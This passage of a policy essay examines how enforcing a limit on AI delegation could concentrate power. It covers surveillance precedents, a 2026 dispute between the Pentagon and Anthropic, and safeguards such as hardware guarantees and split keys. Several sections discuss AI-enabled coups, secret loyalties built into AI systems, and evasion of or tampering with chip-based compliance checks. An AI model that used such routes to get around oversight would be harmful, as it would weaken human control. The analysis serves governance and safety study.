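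At the same talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is close to the aim of a cap on delegation but is a general principle with no means of enforcement.

China has also founded an international body. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed its treaty in July. China Economic Review (2026), in *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, reports that the organisation is outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years.

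The organisation's founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The article mentions no inspectors or penalties, so for now the organisation looks more like a forum for cooperation and development than an enforcer. It could host negotiations, but the US government is unlikely to accept a Chinese-led body in Shanghai as a neutral judge of American compliance.

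The United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips days before the summit. It is using its control over suppliers to stay ahead of China, which makes it harder to present that control as a neutral way to enforce a shared limit.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The two governments could begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and letting each other's inspectors visit a few. The visits would reveal almost nothing about delegation in ordinary firms, but they would show whether each government is willing to admit the other's inspectors.

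## How enforcement concentrates power

The purpose of a limit on AI delegation is to keep people in charge of their own societies. An enforcer could impose the limit on every firm and ministry and then take charge itself. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Violators look like everyone else, so the enforcer has to know what ordinary firms do, and has to be able to cut off or overpower those that disobey.
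2. Powers of this kind spread beyond their original purpose and outlast it.
3. The enforcer has to use AI heavily itself, so it depends on fewer people who might refuse a bad order.

If all three hold, enforcing the limit would probably give a small group power that nobody else can check.

An enforcer could gain this power by four routes, each of which also has a legitimate use.

| Route to power | Legitimate use | Possible abuse |
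|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyone's activity | Find a firm that lets AI place its orders | Find out who supplies or employs the government's critics |
| Discretion to cut people off | Suspend a violator's AI account | Suspend a newspaper's account before an election |
| A standing coercive force | Seize an illegal chip cluster | Seize an opposition party's computers |
| Exemption from the limit | Let AI sort a billion records | Run the police with few people who might refuse |

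Most states already have some of these powers, but different organizations usually hold them. A tax office knows a lot about firms but has no troops, and an electricity company can cut off a customer but can't read the customer's messages. An enforcer that held all four powers could use what it learned from one to decide where to apply another.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for accepting such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

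Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

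Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would not stop the few people who wanted to destroy a city regardless of what happened to them, so the state would have to catch them before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

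Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build it. The hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. Even a system that a government builds but leaves switched off creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But a careful project in calm times might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis.

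Gradual disempowerment belongs to another of Bostrom's categories, in which many people each do a little harm, as in his example of a more severe version of global warming. He thinks such cases don't call for more surveillance unless the harmful conduct is very hard to observe, because the damage builds up slowly and the state can punish polluters afterwards. Delegation also does its damage slowly, but it is hard to observe, so the surveillance needed depends on how much evasion the limit can survive. If the enforcer needs to remove only one violator in eleven each year, as in the earlier calculation, ordinary inspections may be enough. If it needs to remove one in three, the premise that enforcement requires knowledge of everyone becomes much more plausible.

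Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but would be extremely hesitant to accept a panopticon. Nielsen asks whether anyone could design surveillance that makes people freer. Apple knows far more about its customers than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet it seems to have done much less harm. Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it both suppresses catastrophic risks and protects liberties. Nielsen sees plenty of room for improvement because most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and no competition.

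This is still a research question, not a design. Part of the answer to the puzzle about Apple may be that Apple can't arrest anyone, whereas an enforcer would have both a technology company's knowledge and a state's power to punish. Nielsen also observes that surveillance tends towards monopoly more naturally than computing does, and is uneasy about how much power technical solutions give the people who build them.

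In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle, leading gradually to totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. The main illustration is a character in a novel who turns against humanity after being persecuted, so the argument is only a hypothesis. Ćirković also concedes that totalitarian states might be good at suppressing harms caused by many small actions. A cap on delegation addresses harm of that kind, so heavy surveillance might well work, and a government that saw it working would have little reason to give it up.

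### How monitoring powers spread

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during wars and depressions and afterwards gives up only part of what it gained. A 1917 law gave the president wartime powers over financial dealings with the enemy, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country. Income tax withholding began as a war measure in 1943 and never ended. The federal policing that grew up under Prohibition also outlasted it.

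More recent cases show officials finding new uses for information they already hold. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the archive for an American's name or email address. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The FBI had looked up 133 people arrested during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. It then tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023.

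Chinese officials misused a power to exclude people during the pandemic. Each person's phone displayed a health code, and a red code barred its holder from public transport and most public places. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, and many found that their codes had turned red although they had no link to an infection. The city investigated itself and found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of those responsible. The officials had needed no new law or equipment. Under a delegation cap, a firm's access to its AI account would depend on a similar entry in a database.

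Governments sometimes give up monitoring powers. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 to help with conscription, rationing and security. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the register behind the cards by 1950, and police routinely demanded the cards from motorists. In 1951 judges upheld the conviction of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime security law in this way. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, nearly seven years after the war. Britain legislated for identity cards again in 2006, but a new government scrapped that scheme in 2010 and destroyed its register.

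These cases support the premise that monitoring powers spread, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because people write more about abuses than about archives that nobody misused. Abuses are also most likely to be discovered where courts or auditors can look for them. Unlike an archive of AI use, Britain's cards were visible to the public and became a nuisance to almost everyone. A firm would not know when an official had searched its activity logs, so resentment would build much more slowly.

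### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the government. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power by doing the work of people who might otherwise refuse. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

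Refusing orders has mattered in the past. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power and ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom has an independent 3% chance of refusing or telling the press. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to 86%. Real people influence each other, so they may all refuse or all obey, but a ruler who depends on fewer people still has fewer who could refuse or tell the press.

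Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify two further dangers. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, and a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Enforcing a delegation cap risks both, because the enforcer's monitoring software would run inside much of the economy and the cap would restrict everyone's use of AI except the enforcer's. A limit that binds ordinary firms but exempts the security services would therefore make a coup easier than having no limit, at least by this route.

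Surveillance also takes less labour than it used to. By the late 1980s the Stasi needed about 91,000 full-time staff and around 180,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian states.

The premise is still only partly true of enforcers. Software can suspend an account or rank suspects, but searching a building or making an arrest usually takes people. In the earlier example, an enforcer that used AI to flag firms but left investigations to people would still employ about 880 investigators, any of whom could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. How far the enforcer can replace them with AI depends largely on what its exemption from the limit covers.

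### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The companies that supply AI can also refuse to help. A dispute in 2026 tested how much protection this offers.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

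In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law would be a weak safeguard.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

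Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Officials had also kept negotiating a contract with the company they called a security risk. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could punish a critic this way. A Pentagon official insisted that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

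The government had made a parallel designation under a different statute, and that designation went to a federal appeals court in Washington. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court upheld it two to one in September. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

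The Pentagon's position is defensible in principle. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could decide what an army may do would have unaccountable power. But the case suggests that a supplier's refusal protects the public only briefly. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, so the Pentagon could buy from them instead. Nine months after the deadline, the courts had not settled whether the government may punish a company for refusing.

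An official who enforced a delegation cap would have more leverage than the Pentagon did, because the official could threaten to withdraw a provider's permission to serve anyone. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide gives some idea of how quickly such a threat could be carried out.

### Would a lasting limit end in tyranny?

Opponents of a pause in AI development argue that enforcement would have to keep expanding, because more people can build AI as it gets cheaper. Eventually, they say, only a global police state could stop them all, and it might be impossible to remove. Matthew Barnett notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the increase.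 Algorithms also improve, often through small experiments and published ideas, so stopping that progress would mean policing what people write.

The monitoring required under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could expand quickly. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the treaty's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters would have to drop to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. Their ban on much AI research would slow the expansion of monitoring, but it would require watching researchers as well as chips.

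Growth in the number of chips also makes a pause harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that if compute keeps growing while everyone complies, a project that starts in secret can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves inspectors less time to find it.

Nuclear controls are a less reassuring precedent for AI because they require less surveillance. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government that controls the supply doesn't have to watch what people do with the electricity. AI chips have thousands of harmless uses, and nobody has found a way to single out the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone else's privacy. There is also no clear boundary between AI and other software, so a regulator could gradually extend its authority to most computing.

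A pause might also last much longer than its supporters intended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but governments might require proof that an AI system is safe before ending a pause, and Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone could provide it for decades. He put the chance that open-ended restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

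Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted AI carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. Stopping its development would give societies time to work out how to govern it. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of some nuclear research, so parts of their scheme would extend existing powers.

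The critics are right if the limit has to last until ordinary computers are powerful enough to be dangerous, a research ban can't prevent that without similar repression, and nobody can dismantle the enforcer afterwards. Scher and colleagues are right if superintelligence is close, it would either escape human control or make its owners too powerful to challenge, and enforcement can stay narrow until a safer path exists. Both could be right about different periods, since a limit that is safe for five years might become tyrannical if it lasts thirty.

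A simple comparison shows what matters most. Let *q* be the chance that a few people gain permanent power if there is no limit, *r* the fraction of that risk that the limit removes, and *e* the chance that the enforcer itself gains permanent power. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the limit makes permanent rule by a few less likely only if

*e* < *r* × *q*

Suppose *q* is 20%. If a ban on superintelligence removes half of that risk, it is worth having as long as the enforcer has less than a 10% chance of becoming a tyrant. A cap on delegation by ordinary firms would remove much less of the risk, because few people could use purchasing software to seize a country. If the cap removes a tenth of the risk, the enforcer's chance of becoming a tyrant has to be below 2%. These numbers are invented, but the reply by Scher and colleagues works only if *r* is large, which it is not in the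 case of the parts manufacturer.

The enforcer of a delegation cap would probably also be more dangerous than the enforcer of a ban on superintelligence. Inspectors enforcing the ban could start with large data centres, while those enforcing the cap would have to inspect ordinary offices from the start. The ban could end once researchers knew how to control superintelligence, but the cap would need enforcing for as long as AI is cheaper than people, because firms would want to break it. There is also less reason to rush into accepting a dangerous enforcer, since a country that finds it has delegated too much can usually still tighten its rules, at least in the early years.

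The reply still mostly holds for armies, police forces and the ministries that direct them. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, delegating these bodies' work to AI could give a few people control of a country even if no one builds superintelligence. There are also few such bodies, so limiting what they delegate would not require monitoring a million firms. But an enforcer would rely on these same bodies for force, and they are the most likely to ask for an exemption.

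## Limiting what the enforcer can do

An enforcer can't misuse information it never receives or a switch that nobody built. A designer should therefore choose the equipment first, then write laws to limit whatever power remains, and then set up institutions to detect when officials break them.

### Chips that prove a single fact

An enforcer learns much less about everyone's activity if a chip can prove that its owner obeyed a rule without revealing anything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. For example, a developer that trains a model on 1,000 H100-equivalents for 4.6 days might have to prove that the run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP.

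1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its AI chip performs for the run.
2. The processors exchange signed counts, which add up to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. A processor compares the total with the limit and signs a statement that the run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.
4. An inspector confirms that the signature is genuine and that nobody has opened the enclosures.

The inspector learns that the developer complied, but not the exact total, the code or the data. The method is less useful for a delegation cap, because a chip could confirm that every order from the parts manufacturer's purchasing agent carried a manager's digital signature, but not that the manager had read it.

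The proof fails if someone tampers with the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that if the enclosure is used solely for verification, it only has to make large-scale tampering detectable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. This testing would have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but a 1.6% chance of discovering a batch of 16, which is enough to run the largest openly available models.

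The enforcer could also tamper with the chips by hiding a flaw that makes them reveal more than the agreed fact. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is for two rival blocs to each supply a guarantee processor for the device, which locks if the processors' outputs differ. A mismatch would expose the flaw, unless the blocs colluded.

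### Proving compliance or switching chips off

A chip that only proves facts gives the enforcer no new way to cut anyone off. The owner knows what the chip is proving and can refuse an unlawful demand, though this protects the owner only if the enforcer doesn't treat every refusal as an admission of guilt.

Other designs go further: chips could block a forbidden computation, such as training above a threshold, or stop working unless a government renewed their licence. The licence is more dangerous because it lets officials single out one owner. A built-in rule applies to everyone, but it could still target one country by slowing a type of chip that only that country uses. Baker and colleagues also urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools.

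The rules built into chips need updates, and Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after a set period, such as three months. If the states that approve updates can't agree on the next one, every chip locks. One state could exploit this by secretly freeing its own chips from the rules and then refusing to sign updates for everyone else's. Letting a majority of the states extend the current rules would reduce this danger. The chips could also permanently allow small clusters and certain approved models, so that a newspaper, for example, would keep some access to AI whatever the enforcer did.

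For ordinary firms, the proof-only design seems clearly better. A switch might be worth the risk for the largest training sites, but only if no single body controls it.

### Splitting the key

Suppose a shutdown order needs approval from three of five bodies: the enforcement agency, a court, a legislative committee, a privacy regulator and a foreign partner. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split one secret key in this way. Take the secret number 7 and hide it in the curve

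*y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

The five bodies receive the curve's heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points determine the whole curve, including its height at *x* = 0, which is the secret. The first three bodies can calculate it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that two bodies together learn nothing about the secret.

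If a key is split into pieces, whoever combines them has the whole key and could use it again. It is safer to give each body its own key and have the chip obey only orders with three valid signatures.

Suppose an order needs signatures from three of five bodies. If each body independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.9%. If each has a 90% chance of approving a justified order, that order succeeds about 99% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would block nearly all abuse, but also about 41% of justified orders. The protection depends on the bodies being independent. A president who appoints the heads of three of them can effectively approve orders alone. Publishing who signed each order would help outsiders notice if the same three always agreed.

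Splitting control among several people already works outside AI. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs three of seven trusted people to unlock the key that secures the top level of that system. It broadcasts the ceremonies where they do this, and postponed one in 2020 because a safe would not open.

The chips are much less mature. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chip-based checks could probably be evaded until engineers made substantial progress. The complete guarantee processor was still a proposal. A government could already require several signatures to suspend an AI account or open an archive of activity logs, since neither needs new chips.

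### Legal limits

| Safeguard | Route to power it narrows | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Knowledge of everyone's activity | Legislators keep adding purposes | Searches unrelated to the cap |
| Warrant to open a firm's records | Knowledge of everyone's activity | The judge hears only the agency | Audits find facts that the agency left out |
| Published orders | Knowledge, and discretion to cut people off | Delay and redaction | A growing backlog of secret orders |
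| Appeal before a cut-off | Discretion to cut people off | The agency calls every case an emergency | Most cut-offs skip the appeal |
| Compensation | Discretion to cut people off | The agency won't admit mistakes | Many reversals but few payments |
| Automatic expiry | All four, including the exemption from the limit | Legislators renew out of habit | Renewals without hearings or changes |

A firm should normally keep its AI account until a tribunal has heard its appeal. In an emergency, the enforcer could suspend the account before the hearing, but the suspension should lapse within, for example, seven days unless a judge extends it. The enforcer should not repeat Michigan's practice of treating silence as an admission.

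If the enforcer must compensate firms it wrongly cuts off, it has a reason to check its evidence. The strict screening test described earlier flagged 490 innocent firms. If the enforcer cut them all off and each lost $100,000, it would owe $49 million. An agency that must pay for its mistakes also has a reason to deny them, so the tribunal should decide who is owed money and set a deadline for payment.

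### What the US surveillance court shows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reviewed US government requests for secret surveillance since the late 1970s, usually without hearing from anyone on the other side. By 2012 it had refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court, rejected that description. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* quotes him as saying that about 20% of applications had to change before the court approved them.

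How strict the court appears depends heavily on whether one counts final or draft applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified only eight, or about 3%. But the government first submits drafts, which it may change or withdraw when the court objects. Of 257 draft applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely, so it changed or refused 39%. Figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts imply that the equivalent share in 2024 was about 26%.

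The court therefore provides some check on the government, but a judge who hears only one side can't easily tell what the government has left out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications. The court had also secretly allowed the government to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The public learned of this only from a leak in 2013, and an appeals court later held that the law had never authorised the programme.

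Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015 with a law that also requires the court to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. The law also requires the yearly figures that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes. In 2024 Congress extended the use of advisers to the court's reviews of surveillance under Section 702. The court made seven such appointments that year. The advisers help the court but do not represent the people under surveillance.

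Some evidence suggests that rules can restrain searches even without warrants. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans kept falling, to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 7,413. These are the government's own counts, and even when searches fall, the remaining ones are not necessarily better justified.

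A court that oversees a delegation cap should have a lawyer who argues against the enforcer in every important case. Auditors should also compare a random sample of approved applications with the underlying files, since approval rates would not have exposed the errors in the Page case.

### What happens when powers expire

Legislators often renew powers they first describe as temporary. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress then made 14 of them permanent. Section 702 has had an expiry date since 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that every renewal set a new date, and that Congress generally used the renewals to change the law. So expiry dates gave critics a chance to bargain even when Congress renewed the power.

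Some powers do lapse. The Patriot Act's expanded power to demand business records expired in March 2020, and the law reverted to its 1998 version, except for certain investigations and offences that predate the expiry. The government filed only three applications for business records in 2025.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that lawmakers had been arguing over whether the FBI should need a warrant to read Americans' messages. A compromise seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, known for using a housing post to attack the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while he was the president's pick. In this case the expiry date worked as a check, because it let legislators withhold the power from someone they did not trust with it.

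Yet the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) says the approval runs through March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. The March order was still secret in early December. Intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore the law.

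An expiry clause for a delegation cap should therefore end existing orders along with the law, and require the enforcer to delete its data within a fixed period. If legislators do nothing, the enforcer should lose its powers and firms should keep their computers, which is the opposite of what happens when chip updates expire.

### Dividing the enforcer

One agency should collect data, a court should judge cases, and ordinary police or tax officials should carry out penalties. The agency then has no armed force of its own and has to convince another body before anyone seizes a computer. This arrangement fails if one leader controls all three bodies, or if they share data informally. A log of every data search, kept where the agencies can't alter it, would show whether the police were using data meant only for inspectors.

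Outside auditors should examine those records and test the enforcer's use of AI by planting errors, as inspectors would at a firm. The auditors also need protection from dismissal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American surveillance programmes, including Section 702. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with too few to make formal decisions. If an auditor suddenly stops publishing, that is an obvious warning sign, but it is useful only if someone else can act on it.

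Rotating inspectors between firms makes it harder for a manager to build a corrupt relationship with any one inspector. It also wastes knowledge, because a new inspector has to learn how each firm works. If recorded violations jump when a new inspector arrives, the previous one may have been careless or corrupt.

The IAEA has handled commercial secrets for decades, and its statute forbids staff to disclose them. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to the agency. Under the agency's stronger inspection agreements, a state can also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still do their job. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors follow agreed routes through the centrifuge halls, so they can look for unauthorised changes without learning how the machines work.

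States can also refuse particular inspectors, which protects them from suspected spies but is open to abuse. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. Weak protection, however, can leave states open to spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons, to spy on Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, whereas its successor employed its own. Inspectors of a delegation cap should likewise work for the inspectorate, and should not be allowed to take jobs with competitors of firms they have recently inspected.

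Member states need a way to leave if the enforcer becomes abusive, but a right to withdraw also helps states that cheat. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A long notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends, would give other members time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie think proof-only agreements may be more stable than built-in rules partly because they are easier to leave. If one state cheats, the others can stop complying at once, so the first state gains little by cheating. Under built-in rules, the others would first have to free their own chips from those rules. This argument is stronger for a race between two states than for delegation, where states that left in response would also let their own firms automate without limit.

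### Relying on resilience instead

A society that could withstand the harm from AI would need less enforcement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences. They favour reforming institutions over trying to stop progress or shield existing arrangements from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses ways to improve resilience without emergency powers, and why governments have been reluctant to fund these measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) applies a similar approach to several risks, including loss of control to AI decision-makers.

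Resilience has a large advantage here, because training more people to run a hospital without AI doesn't give anyone detailed information about every firm. But we may not be able to build it in time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Resilience also does not remove the pressure to delegate. In the earlier example of ten competing firms, automating a task saved one firm $60 and caused $100 of harm, shared equally among all ten. Suppose better institutions reduce the harm to $80. A firm that automates alone now gains $52 instead of $50, so it has slightly more reason to automate. If all ten automate, each has a net loss of $20 per task instead of $40. The conflict between private and shared interests disappears only if the harm falls below $60.

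Whether it could fall that far depends on the kind of harm. Backup systems can limit the damage from an outage, but they don't restore the influence workers had when firms needed them. It would help more to keep people able to take the work back. The parts manufacturer could switch off its purchasing agent for a day each quarter and have its remaining staff choose suppliers and place the orders. The firm would still face competitive pressure to cut those staff, so the drill would need enforcement too, but an inspector could watch it without reading the firm's messages.
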